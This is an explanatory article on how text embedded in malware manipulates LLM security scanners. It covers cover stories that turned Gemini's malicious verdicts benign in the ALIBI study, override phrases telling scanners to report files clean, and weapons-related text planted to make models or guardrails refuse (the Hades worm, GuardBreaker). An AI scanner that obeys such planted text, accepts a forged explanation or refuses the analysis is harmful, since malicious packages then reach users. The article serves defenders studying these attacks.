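# Attacks that make an LLM security scanner approve malicious content or stop answering

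## What is an LLM decision chokepoint, and how can it be attacked?

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now help with security screening by reading submissions such as files, emails and software packages and reporting whether they look dangerous. Antivirus engines have long matched files against patterns from known malware. A language model can describe in plain words what an unfamiliar program does, and it sometimes catches malware for which no pattern exists yet. But whoever made the suspect content wrote part of what the model reads, and can include sentences meant to influence the model.

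The effect of such sentences depends on how the model's answer is used. Some organisations show it to an analyst, who weighs it with other evidence, while others let a program act on it without human review. A decision chokepoint is a step in a pipeline where one model's output decides whether content passes. An attacker only has to change or prevent that one answer, because there is no second check.

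Marketplaces for AI agents offer clear examples. An agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands or send messages, and a skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that equips an agent for a new task. ClawHub is the public skill marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), the security firm Koi Research audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, a count it later raised to 824 as the marketplace grew. In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that it would scan every submission automatically and use a language model's verdict to decide which ones to publish.

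### One package, from upload to verdict

The documentation for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a later scanning tool, uses a deliberately malicious skill from the security firm Trail of Bits as its example. The skill's stated purpose is to summarise a spreadsheet file, but when it runs, it also prints all environment variables, where many programs keep passwords and access keys. Suppose someone had uploaded it to ClawHub under the rules OpenClaw announced in February.

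ClawHub would first have packed the files into a ZIP archive with a small metadata file on the publisher and version history, and computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the archive. It would then have checked whether VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files for malware, already had an AI verdict for that hash. A new skill has none, so ClawHub would have sent the archive to VirusTotal for analysis by Code Insight, an LLM analyser built on Google's Gemini.

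Code Insight started with the skill's instruction file, then went on to the scripts and other resources that the file refers to. Compiled programs need more preparation because their decompiled code is often too long for even the largest models. According to *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025), VirusTotal therefore gives Gemini only the code's entry points, key imports and exports, relevant strings and summaries of selected functions.

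The attacker supplies nearly all of this material. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on LLM malware analysers, lists strings, section names, imported functions and file metadata among the evidence that a malware author can shape. Much of it does not affect how the program runs. Comments in a script and unused blocks of text in a compiled file never execute, yet the extraction step can pass both to the model along with the working code.

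The operator then adds instructions that specify what to look for, which labels to use, and what form the answer should take. The attacker does not control these instructions. In the threat model of Choi and colleagues, the attacker can submit a file and see the answer, but cannot inspect the operator's prompt, the model's weights and settings, or the processing that follows. Their main test also allows only one query per file, so the attacker cannot refine the text by trial and error. An attacker might be able to refine it over repeated submissions to a public marketplace such as ClawHub, which displayed the scan results on every skill's page.

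After the model replies, a program has to extract the verdict. ClawScan does this with a schema, a template of the fields that the answer must contain. The model is supposed to reply with a single structured object that fits the schema. The last component is the rule that acts on the verdict. Under the February rules, a benign verdict approved the skill automatically, a suspicious verdict left it available with a warning, and a malicious verdict blocked the download.

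The attacker cannot edit that rule either, but the verdict can depend on it. In OpenClaw's sample output for the spreadsheet skill, Cisco's scanner rates the skill safe with no findings, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector reports two issues and recommends caution. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a study of such scanners, counts a SkillSpector result as malicious only if the recommendation is "do not install", so by that standard neither scanner caught the skill.

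### Instructions and evidence in one sequence

A language model receives the operator's instructions and the suspect content as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. The operator can put labels around the content and tell the model to treat it as evidence, but the labels are also text, and whether the model follows them depends on its training. Today's language models can't guarantee that they will never treat the content as instructions. Database software dealt with a similar problem by letting programs send commands and user data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command.

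*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also attributes the problem to generative models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The security company ESET calls the lack of a dependable boundary between data and instructions an architectural weakness of current LLMs.

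An attacker can exploit this weakness through indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in content that a model will read to change what the model does. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which the system's user enters the text. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in a document, web page or other resource that the system later takes in, and the user is often the victim. A marketplace scanner's user is the marketplace, so an attack can harm both the marketplace and everyone who installs what the scanner approves.

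Planted text can be override text, which contains an instruction to ignore the task or return a given verdict, or a cover story, which gives a false innocent explanation for suspicious features without any instruction. Choi and colleagues class their own cover story as indirect prompt injection because of the channel through which it reaches the model. They stress that it works differently, because the model still follows the operator's instructions but draws the wrong conclusion from doctored evidence. Their classification seems right, since the NIST definition also depends on how the text arrives. A filter that searches the content for commands may still miss a cover story.

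Some pipelines take explanations directly from publishers. ClawHub's user guide *Security Audits* (June 2026 copy) lists context from the publisher as an input to its risk analysis, along with the skill's files and other scanners' findings. Publishers need some way to explain why a skill requests a password, but a dishonest publisher can use the same channel to mislead the analysis.

Attackers can also exploit a model's safety measures to make the scanner refuse, or decline its task. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with building weapons. Many systems also add guardrails, which are safety filters outside the model that can block its input or output. Vassilev and colleagues describe guardrails that are separate language models, with their own prompts or training, which classify text as harmful or undesirable. A refusal trigger is text that an attacker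 embeds to make the model or a guardrail refuse. ESET found one in a script from an attack on a target in Ukraine.

The source of a refusal affects what the rest of the pipeline receives. An input guardrail can block a file before the analysing model reads it, and an output guardrail can withhold a verdict the model has already written. If the model itself declines, it may reply with an ordinary polite paragraph, which a carelessly written program could mistake for a finished scan.

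### Three outcomes and two failure rules

An attacker succeeds most plainly when the scanner completes its scan and returns a correctly formatted answer that labels malicious content benign. A smaller change in the verdict can also help the attacker. If embedded text had moved a skill's verdict from malicious to suspicious under ClawHub's February rules, the skill would have stayed available for download with a warning. Choi and colleagues count such downgrades as partial successes because security teams often work through their queues in order of severity, so a milder label can delay the analysis.

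A non-answer is any outcome without a usable verdict, such as a refusal, malformed output, a timeout or an incomplete reading. Incomplete readings are the hardest to notice, because a model that received only the first part of a file can still return a well-formed benign verdict on that part. The pipeline will detect this only if it tracks how much of the file the model read.

The remaining outcome is that legitimate content gets blocked, which usually happens without an attacker. Quintero and colleagues describe a case in which Code Insight labelled a component of Hopper, a tool for taking programs apart, as malicious. The model described the component's behaviour accurately but had no context about its intended use. The behaviour would be alarming in an unknown program but was normal for this component. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*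 (2026) cites several earlier comparisons in which LLMs raised frequent false alarms and gave answers that varied from run to run.

Whether a non-answer helps the attacker depends on how the operator wrote the surrounding program. If the scanner doesn't answer, a fail-open pipeline lets the content through, while a fail-closed pipeline holds it until another check, such as a second scanner or a person, clears it.

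| Scanner output | Action in a fail-open pipeline | Action in a fail-closed pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Lets the content pass | Lets the content pass |
| Suspicious | Follows the operator's rule: warning or review | Follows the operator's rule: warning or review |
| Malicious | Blocks the content | Blocks the content |
| Non-answer | Lets the content pass | Holds the content until something else clears it |

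The columns differ only in the last row. A malicious file that the scanner judges benign gets through in both, so failing closed does not stop a successful cover story or override text. Failing closed does remove the direct benefit of a refusal trigger, but it also holds harmless files that the scanner could not process.

Operators can accidentally let unscanned files through if their program blocks an item only when the verdict is "malicious" and publishes everything else. If the LLM refuses to answer, the program publishes the file. ESET therefore advises businesses to find out what their tool does when it refuses or cannot finish a task.

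ClawHub's documentation contains a fail-closed rule. One of its scanners, Tencent's A.I.G, could not inspect packaged Python bytecode, a compiled form of Python code. OpenClaw states that until Tencent ships a fix, ClawHub rejects any skill containing such files before the scanner runs, rather than holding it for review. For other non-answers, ClawHub uses the labels "Pending" for an audit that has not finished and "Error" for one that could not be completed. These labels keep a failed scan from looking like a clean one, but on their own they do not stop an installation. ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, which survives in a copy from May 2026, describes a stronger safeguard for slow scans, in which new uploads stay in a pending state until the LLM review settles.

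### What "availability" means for a scanner

Security engineers classify attacks partly by the property they damage, which here is integrity or availability. Vassilev and colleagues describe an integrity violation as one that forces a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. A false benign verdict fits this description. Malware researchers also call it evasion, the older term for altering a sample so that a classifier mislabels it.

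The same taxonomy defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of the ability of "other users or processes" to get timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions. A non-answer fits this definition because the pipeline is a process that doesn't get the verdict it needs. Vassilev and colleagues list several ways to cause an availability breakdown through indirect prompt injection. The planted text can give the model a time-consuming task to do before it answers, tell it that it may not use certain tools, or distort the format of its output so that later steps break or receive nothing.

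For a chokepoint, availability means the pipeline's ability to get a usable verdict on the item it is checking. An attack on availability usually suggests an outage that affects everyone, but a refusal trigger in one package leaves the scanner working normally for every other package. The attacker ultimately wants the malware approved, and a fail-open pipeline approves it when the verdict is missing, just as it would after a false benign verdict. The model has then suffered an availability failure, while the pipeline as a whole has suffered an integrity failure because it approved what it exists to stop.

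### Which deployed systems decide, and which advise

Code Insight has an advisory role on VirusTotal's own service. Quintero and colleagues describe its output as a fast first sorting of files by apparent risk, to complement conventional engines and human experts. Their test shows why operators want it. On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal received 9,981 Apple program files that were new to it. Code Insight labelled 164 of them malicious, while more than 70 antivirus engines together flagged 67. Some of the extra detections were real malware that every engine had missed, but others were only dubious software, and VirusTotal ran the evaluation itself.

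In February 2026, ClawHub made the same analyser a decision-maker by connecting it to automatic approval, which required no change to the model. OpenClaw warned at the time that a clean scan did not prove a skill safe and that scanning would miss some threats, including carefully written prompt injections. ClawHub still published skills that received a benign verdict without further review.

ClawHub has since changed its pipeline. By June 2026 it used VirusTotal only as supporting evidence. In the production set-up that OpenClaw published in July, SkillSpector and a rule-based scanner pass their findings to a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which can inspect the skill itself and writes the final verdict. The judge has more evidence than Code Insight had alone, but the decision still rests with one model, which works from a copy of the attacker's files.

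When Microsoft Defender, a security product for businesses, analyzes a file, a person still makes the decision. An analyst selects the file and clicks "Analyze", and the Copilot assistant returns a report with an overview of the file, details of its contents and a summary of Copilot's assessment. The report can also show certificates, strings and calls to system functions, which the analyst can use to check the summary.

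An advisory model can become a chokepoint if nobody checks the files it calls benign. Quintero and colleagues estimate that even in large operations, human analysts reverse-engineered fewer than 1% of new files. If a team examines only the files that the model ranks as risky, a file that the model summarizes as benign gets no human review unless another detector flags it.

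## Can embedded text make a scanner call malware harmless?

Embedded text can make a scanner call malware harmless, at least under laboratory conditions. Choi and colleagues took 35 malicious Windows files that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly labelled malicious, added a cover story to each, and got a benign verdict on 30 of them. Override text produced no benign verdicts on the same files. Security researchers have also found text aimed at AI scanners in real malware, but those cases seldom show whether it worked.

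### Orders and explanations

Override text works only if the model follows it instead of the operator's prompt. If the spreadsheet skill from the previous section contained an order to report it as benign, that order would conflict with the operator's instructions. A model that detects the conflict can also treat the order as a warning sign, since a developer has no honest reason to put instructions for a security scanner in a spreadsheet tool.

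A cover story creates no such conflict. In the same skill, it might describe printing environment variables as a routine diagnostic step. The model still finds the code that prints them. But if it accepts the explanation, it returns a benign verdict in the right format with orderly reasoning, so an operator who checks the reply for signs of disobedience will find none.

Training a scanner to resist cover stories is also much harder than training it to ignore commands. A scanner can learn to disregard orders inside a file because few files have a legitimate reason to give it any. (Agent skills are an exception, since they consist largely of instructions for a model.) But legitimate software is full of product names, comments and documentation that help a scanner interpret unusual behaviour, so it can't sensibly be trained to disregard every description. Code Insight raised its false alarm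 over the Hopper component because it lacked this kind of context. A scanner therefore has to consider descriptions without assuming they are true.

An attacker can also combine an order with a false claim, as in several known cases.

### Text aimed at scanners in real malware

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program that its author named Skynet. A user in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded it to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program contained a message telling any AI that read it to forget its earlier instructions, take on a different job and reply with a fixed phrase reporting that it had found no malware.

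The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both continued the analysis and did not follow the embedded instructions. These were quick checks, not a benchmark, but they are the only direct evidence on Skynet's effect. Check Point Research thought the wording was clumsy and that such an attack would need far more skill to succeed.

It is unclear whether Skynet was meant for real use. The program checked for virtual machines, which analysts often use to study malware safely, and it unpacked a client for the anonymity network Tor. But it set up resources that it never used, and it printed the contents of sensitive files to its own output instead of sending them to an attacker. Check Point Research could only guess at the motive, suggesting practical interest, technical curiosity or a personal statement.

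The second case did real harm, though probably not because of its embedded text. In December 2025, the security firm Koi reported on eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Its name imitated a popular add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks code for errors. When a developer installed the package, it collected the machine's environment variables, which can include passwords, and sent them to the attacker. Version 1.2.1 also included an unused string that contained an instruction to forget everything previously known, followed by a claim that the code was legitimate and had been tested internally. The instruction is override text, and the claim is a very thin cover story because it gives no reason why a code checker would collect passwords.

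Koi says it doesn't know whether the string fooled any security tool. The package's nearly 17,000 downloads can't settle the question, because Koi gives no separate count for version 1.2.1 and the malicious code goes back to version 1.1.3. The package's survival also has a simpler explanation. Package Analysis, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, had identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, but vulnerability databases did not extend the warning to later versions, and npm removed none of them. The package could therefore have collected all its downloads without any AI scanner making a mistake. The only AI scanner that encounters the string in Koi's account is Koi's own, and it raised an alarm because of the string.

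*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines 84 malware samples that Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The samples come from four families, all of which contain natural-language text meant to influence automated analysis. Fetterman regards FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, as the first malware of this type. The script begins with a comment, addressed to AI tools, that they need not analyse it and that it is a harmless piece of arithmetic, though it contains no such arithmetic.

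Over the following 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts that were not FRUITSHELL variants and came from at least four separate actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) adds that Talos traced one evasion text to a red-team instructor, who teaches simulated attacks, and that the text later appeared in unrelated malware. The copying shows that attackers expect AI tools to read their files, but it is poor evidence that the comment works, because pasting in a comment takes almost no effort.

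More cases followed in 2026. In June, *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the research team SentinelLabs had found a Mac backdoor with links to North Korea that used prompt injection against AI triage tools. The security firm StepSecurity found a plainer example in a malicious package on PyPI, the Python counterpart of npm. The embedded prompt told models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean, according to *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (ITmedia, 2026), a Japanese article on ESET's research.

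In test runs Fetterman reported in October 2026, the best techniques for embedding such text steered the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time, much more often than you would expect from Skynet's failures. That figure covers only the best techniques, and it may include outcomes other than a false benign verdict. Fetterman calls the results inconsistent. But an attacker who can upload many packages doesn't need a technique that works every time, so even an unreliable one could be worth adding.

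Fetterman also argues that defenders can always detect this kind of text, because it has to appear in plain language for a model to read it. A simple search would find the FRUITSHELL comment, but the argument is weaker for a cover story, which may look like ordinary product documentation.

Real cases are also an incomplete record, because researchers only write about embedded text they have found. A file whose text fooled every scanner would be missing. To measure the effect, researchers have to scan the same file before and after adding the text.

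### The ALIBI experiment

Choi and colleagues did this with 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection. Their software extracted the metadata, section details, imports and readable strings from each program, and a model used this evidence to classify the program as benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. "Unknown" meant that the model did not judge the program either way. The model also had to state its confidence from 0 to 1 and briefly explain its reasoning.

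Before any attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 35 of the 50 malware programs malicious and gave the other 15 a milder verdict. That 30% miss rate would already be a serious weakness in a scanner that decides alone. The researchers excluded the 15 missed programs because counting benign verdicts on them would have exaggerated the attack's success.

The researchers then added a small block of data that never executes to each program. It described the program as part of a security product and gave innocent reasons for behaviour that a scanner would treat as suspicious. They also changed details such as the file's timestamp to match this story. They left the suspicious imports in the file, and the extraction software still passed them to the model.

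With the cover story in the files, Gemini labelled 30 of the 35 programs benign, one suspicious and four malicious. It labelled none of them benign when the files contained override text instead. Both attacks added text to the same files and targeted the same model, so the 30 changed labels must be due to the content of the cover story, not just the presence of extra text.

The same cover story had a weaker effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Neither model gave any benign verdicts, but both often gave a verdict milder than malicious. The table also shows results for 40 malicious Linux programs, tested with a version of the story adapted to Linux. Its last column shows how many steps short of malicious the verdicts fell on average, on a scale where benign is 0, unknown is 1, suspicious is 2 and malicious is 3.

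| Files | Model | Benign verdicts under attack | All non-malicious verdicts under attack | Average distance from malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Windows programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 (85.7%) | 31 (88.6%) | 2.60 |
| 35 Windows programs | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 (71.4%) | 0.80 |
| 35 Windows programs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 (42.9%) | 0.43 |
| 40 Linux programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 (40.0%) | 18 (45.0%) | 1.25 |
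| 40 Linux programs | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 1 (2.5%) | 0.05 |
| 40 Linux programs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 (7.5%) | 0.10 |

Based on the averages, GPT's 25 non-malicious verdicts add up to 28 steps, so 22 must have been "suspicious" and three "unknown". Claude's 15 add up to 15 steps, so all were "suspicious".

The effect of this depends on the operator's rule. Under ClawHub's February rules, a marketplace for Windows programs would have offered 22 of these 35 malicious programs for download with a warning if it used GPT's verdicts, and 15 if it used Claude's, even though neither model called any of them benign. A marketplace that held every program not judged benign would have offered none of them with either model.

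Choi and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated confidence fell on files whose verdict did not change. GPT's fell by an average of 0.074 on ten files that it called malicious both times, and by 0.068 on nine that it called suspicious both times. Claude's fell by 0.019 on 20 files that it called malicious both times. All three drops are statistically significant, but Claude's is tiny and would change how a file is handled only if the pipeline had a confidence threshold that the file barely met. The scores are also self-reported and may not reflect the models' actual uncertainty.

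Claude's written reasoning suggests why it resisted. Where it kept the malicious verdict, it treated the cover story as evidence against the file. It wrote that legitimate products rarely contain comments excusing their own behaviour to reverse engineers. It also compared the program's imports with those expected of the product the file claimed to be. Gemini received the same evidence and could in principle have made the same comparison. Telling Gemini to distrust such claims reduced its benign verdicts by only about half, as a later section explains.

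### Why some stories work better than others

Choi and colleagues think a cover story succeeds when it explains the behaviour that makes a file look suspicious. They tested this on Gemini by adding each of three stories to the same 35 Windows programs. The first presented the program as an academic sample, without explaining its behaviour, and changed 14 verdicts to benign. The second described the program as part of an authorised penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems, and changed 18. The third presented it as a security product testing itself, and changed 29.

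The third story has the advantage of explaining each suspicious function, because real security products also monitor the keyboard, capture the screen and start with the computer. Authorisation for a penetration test might excuse the same functions in general, but it doesn't explain why any particular one is there. The claims in FRUITSHELL and the npm package explain even less, since they amount to assertions that the code is harmless.

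This comparison used only the words of the story, without the adjusted timestamps and other file details. The full attack flipped the verdicts on 30 programs, one more than the words alone, so the story evidently accounted for nearly all of the effect.

The academic story flipped fewer verdicts to benign than the penetration test did, but it led to more non-malicious verdicts overall, 24 against 21. Gemini often responded to it with "suspicious", perhaps because a bare claim of good intent raised some doubt without settling the matter. An evaluation that counted only benign verdicts would have missed this effect and ranked the academic story last.

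Choi and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weaker results on Linux. Many of the Windows programs behaved in ways that a security product might. The Linux programs looked more like malware that takes over routers and other small connected devices. They contained code for processors common in those devices and simple tools for downloading more files. A story about a security product for Linux computers could explain only some of these traits. Gemini still gave 16 benign verdicts, but GPT and Claude almost always answered "malicious".

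This explanation is plausible, and the comparison of three stories supports it. But the Linux test changed the file format, the malware and the wording of the story all at once, so it cannot show which change affected the result. The researchers also kept only Windows files that Gemini had labelled malicious before the attack, whereas for Linux they calculated the rate over all 40 files and did not report how many each model had labelled malicious beforehand. If Gemini had already missed some of the Linux files, as it missed 15 of the 50 Windows ones, then 40% is not the share of correct verdicts that the attack overturned. A fairer test would try both well-fitting and poorly fitting stories on the same Linux files.

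The researchers also tested the altered Windows programs with Windows Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows. Defender had detected 39 of the 50 originals, but it missed 10 of those 39 after the change. Defender does not interpret the story's meaning as a model does. Choi and colleagues attribute the misses to the added section, strings and metadata, which disturbed the features that Defender matches against known malware. An LLM scanner and a conventional scanner added as a backup may therefore not fail independently, because one alteration can affect both.

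### How far the results can be trusted

The main Windows result is too large to be due to chance, but the samples are small. If the 35 programs were a random sample of similar malware, a 95% confidence interval for Gemini's flip rate would run from about 71% to 94%. GPT and Claude gave no benign verdicts on the 35 programs, and neither did Gemini when the embedded text was override text. By the same method, the true rate in each of these cases could be as high as 10%. A marketplace that receives thousands of files could not treat that possible rate as zero.

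The researchers ran each file through each model once, and models can give different answers to the same question. Gemini's totals were stable when the researchers repeated the attack for comparison with their defence. The attack flipped 29 of the 35 verdicts instead of 30, and the number of non-malicious verdicts was again 31. The paper reports no repeat runs for the other two models.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem for GPT and Claude. The 35 Windows programs are the ones Gemini labelled malicious, but Choi and colleagues count every non-malicious verdict from GPT or Claude on these files as a downgrade, even if that model gave the same verdict before the attack. Their confidence data suggest that this inflates GPT's figure. GPT called nine files suspicious both before and after the attack. If all nine are among the 35, then nine of GPT's 25 counted downgrades were not changes.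 GPT would have called at most 26 of the programs malicious before the attack, and the attack would have downgraded at most 16 of those, or 62%.

The nine files probably belong to the 35. Choi and colleagues describe running GPT and Claude on that subset, and the number of files that each model called malicious both times exactly matches the total for the subset. But the same data include a file that Gemini called suspicious both times, which can't be among the 35 because Gemini had first called all of those malicious. At least some of the confidence data must therefore come from the wider set of 50, so the correction to GPT's figure is likely but unproven. Claude's figure barely depends on this correction, because Claude called only one file suspicious both times.

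Even a corrected figure would lack a proper control. Gemini's benign verdicts have one, because override text on the same files produced no benign verdicts. But Choi and colleagues do not report how often override text produced a milder verdict that was still not benign, and they did not rescan the unaltered files to measure how much verdicts vary without an attack. Some of the milder verdicts from GPT and Claude may therefore be ordinary variation. I expect the cover story accounts for most of them, but we cannot calculate the exact share from this experiment.

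Choi and colleagues state the override result in their introduction without breaking down the verdicts, and a reader can't tell how strong the override text was. Zero out of 35 for one approach does not show that all override text fails, and Fetterman's 35% for the best techniques in real malware is a good reason not to dismiss override text. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a well-fitted cover story worked far better on Gemini 2.5 Pro than the override text the researchers tried.

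The experiment also included no harmless files, such as genuine security products, so it doesn't measure how often Claude would raise false alarms. Claude resisted the story best, but a model could do this either by recognizing that the story was false or by calling most files malicious. Real security products make the same kinds of claims that the attack forged, and a scanner has to accept those claims when they are true.

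The results are also specific to the analyser tested. The models received imports, strings and metadata, but no decompiled code, so they had limited means of checking the story against what the program does. VirusTotal also gives its Code Insight scanner summaries of selected functions, which might expose a false story. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that richer evidence could change the result. They did not test Code Insight or any other deployed LLM scanner, so the 85.7% is not a measure of Code Insight's failure rate, even though both analysers use Gemini. They also did not run the altered programs to confirm that these still worked, relying instead on the sound argument that they had left all the executable code unchanged.

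The most striking result is for an old model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Check Point Research was already calling it a frontier model in June 2025, more than a year before the ALIBI preprint appeared in September 2026. The preprint contains no results for later Gemini models, or for any successor to GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. The three tested models behaved so differently that they give little basis for guessing how a fourth would behave. Providers also update their models in ways that outside researchers can't control, so even repeating the same test might give different results. An operator who wants to know whether a newer scanner accepts such stories will have to test that scanner with the evidence it normally receives and the rule that acts on its verdicts.

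## How can embedded text make a scanner refuse?

An attacker who can't get a benign verdict may still get malware through by preventing any verdict, if the pipeline lets files through when the scanner doesn't give one. One way is to embed text that triggers a refusal. Attackers did this in real malware in at least two campaigns in the summer of 2026. No public report shows that it got them past a deployed scanner, but the software security firm JFrog found in a test that one of the files stopped some widely used AI products from delivering an analysis.

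### Where refusals come from

A scanner can refuse because its model was trained to refuse dangerous requests. If a file contains such a request, for example one for weapon designs, the model may refuse it instead of analyzing the file as the operator asked.

In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) altered harmless code so that models would misread it or refuse to analyse it, to protect the code from copying. They report success rates of up to 70% on seven models, but they count refusals and misreadings together. In a small preliminary test, two open code models each refused in fewer than half of 30 responses.

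A refusal can also come from a guardrail. Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that a guardrail cuts off the model's response and replaces it with a refusal, even if the model was about to identify the malware. The guardrail does not send the file back to the model for a second look. An operator who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model understood the file.

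The remaining method is to embed a refusal test string, which contains no dangerous text. A provider can reserve such a string, a fixed sequence of characters that makes its service refuse, so that developers can check how their software handles refusals. Anthropic documented one for Claude, and anyone who knew it could put it in a file.

The pipeline receives something different in each case. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers whose programs call Claude through its API, lists three refusal formats. The reserved string produced one of them.

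| Source of the refusal | What the program receives from Claude's API |
|---|---|
| Claude's own training | Ordinary text, in the same form as a finished analysis |
| A guardrail that steps in while Claude is writing | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal", sometimes with part of an answer |
| A check that rejects the input | An error code |
| The reserved test string, while it worked | The same response as a guardrail refusal |

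A program can easily misread a refusal written as ordinary text. For example, it might block a file if the reply contains the word "malicious" and publish it otherwise. It would block the file if Claude wrote "I can't help with malicious code" but publish it if Claude wrote "I can't help with this request." A program that checks the reply against a schema would reject both replies because neither contains the required fields.

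Guardrail refusals are clearly labeled, but an operator can still overlook them. They have the HTTP status code for success, so monitoring that only counts errors won't show them. If an operator submits files as a batch, the results list a refused file as "succeeded". In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can have the same stop reason as a turn that ended normally, so the program has to check a separate details field to tell them apart.

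### Weapons text in the Hades packages

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself, in this case through software packages. It steals access keys from developers' computers and uses them to publish infected versions of more packages. According to *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* by the security firm Zscaler, the first wave came in September 2025, and the later waves called Miasma and Hades extended the campaign from npm to PyPI. Zscaler links the early waves to a group known as TeamPCP. It is less certain about the later ones because TeamPCP published the worm's complete source code on 12 May 2026, and anyone could then reuse it.

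The Hades wave reached PyPI in June. The security firm Socket found 37 malicious package files there, and then 23 more (*Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*). *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) examines six of the packages, all biology research tools. The attackers published malicious versions of all six in under a minute on 8 June.

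When a Python program loaded one of these packages, a tampered component ran a JavaScript file of about 5.4 megabytes. The file began with a 99-line comment about biological and nuclear weapons, and the working code started on line 101. The comment had no effect on the worm, but a language model reading the file from the top would read the weapons text before any code.

Socket thinks the comment could disrupt a poorly built pipeline, meaning one that passes the start of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted. The pipeline might refuse, lose track of its task or reach a verdict too early. Socket also points out that the comment doesn't affect other detection methods, such as matching known patterns or watching what a program does.

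Researchers disagree about what the text was for. Socket and Raj describe content that would disrupt an analysis. Cohen examined a file from the same campaign on npm and notes that it contains no request for a safe verdict. StepSecurity, however, describes the override text mentioned in the previous section, with instructions for models to ignore the code and report the package as clean.

StepSecurity and Raj both name version 0.8.101 of the package ensmallen, but they probably examined different files, because Raj found the package's Python start-up code unchanged and StepSecurity found the worm's launcher in that code. The campaign may therefore have used both kinds of text. The difference between them matters to an operator because a scanner that ignores embedded orders can still refuse when it reads about weapons. The Hacker News and Zscaler repeat StepSecurity's description, so they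 aren't independent support for it.

It is also unclear whether the comment ever worked. The attackers used stolen access tokens to publish the packages directly, so their presence on PyPI doesn't mean that a scanner approved them. The security firm Endor Labs, which published Raj's analysis, reported the six packages, and PyPI quarantined them within 30 minutes of publication. By then, stolen data had begun to arrive in the attackers' GitHub account, so some computers had apparently run the worm, but there is no evidence that a scanner's refusal led to those infections.

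OSV's *MAL-2026-5314* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, goes further than the other sources by stating that the text makes LLM scanners skip the file entirely. It names no scanner and reports no test.

There is also weak evidence that AI scanners detected malicious files despite the comment. According to Socket's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades*, Socket's AI detection system identified the first 37 files, and Zscaler's account places the comment in that wave. If both accounts are right, at least one AI-based system detected files that carried the text, perhaps because it did not depend on a language model reading them from the top. Socket's AI scanner also flagged langchain-core-mcp, but that package did not include the JavaScript file with the comment, so the scanner had no refusal trigger to overcome.

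### GuardBreaker

In a simpler case from Ukraine, which ESET named GuardBreaker, a VBScript file (a type of Windows script) contained a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon. The rest of the script downloaded and installed MATCHBOIL, a program that fetches more malware. ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, and says no other group uses MATCHBOIL.

UAC-0099 usually attacks transport and energy organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026). Researchers have also seen it break into networks and pass selected targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's computer emergency response team described the malware chain in July, and ESET drew attention to the comment at the end of August.

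ESET concludes that UAC-0099 was preparing for the possibility that the target's defences included an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group's malware had checked for analysis tools such as IDA, which disassembles programs, and Wireshark, which records network traffic, so the group might well prepare for an AI scanner too. But several security firms had publicly described the Hades text by August, and UAC-0099 could have copied the idea without knowing anything about its target's defences.

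ESET's report doesn't name any scanner that refused to analyze the script or failed to detect it. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (7 September 2026) notes that public reporting had not identified any model or product that the technique had bypassed. ITmedia covered ESET's full article of 10 September and didn't add any such case. GuardBreaker is good evidence that a capable group thinks it's worth trying to make scanners refuse, but it can't show how often this works.

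### JFrog's test of one file

Cohen's test for JFrog comes closer to measuring the effect. He took a file from the npm side of the campaign in June 2026, with weapons-related text at the top and heavily disguised code below. He then gave it to several AI products in the ways people commonly use them, including chatbot websites, direct API calls, the coding agent Claude Code, and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

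Every Claude setup blocked the analysis. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a guardrail blocked Gemini's response over the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and the disguised code.

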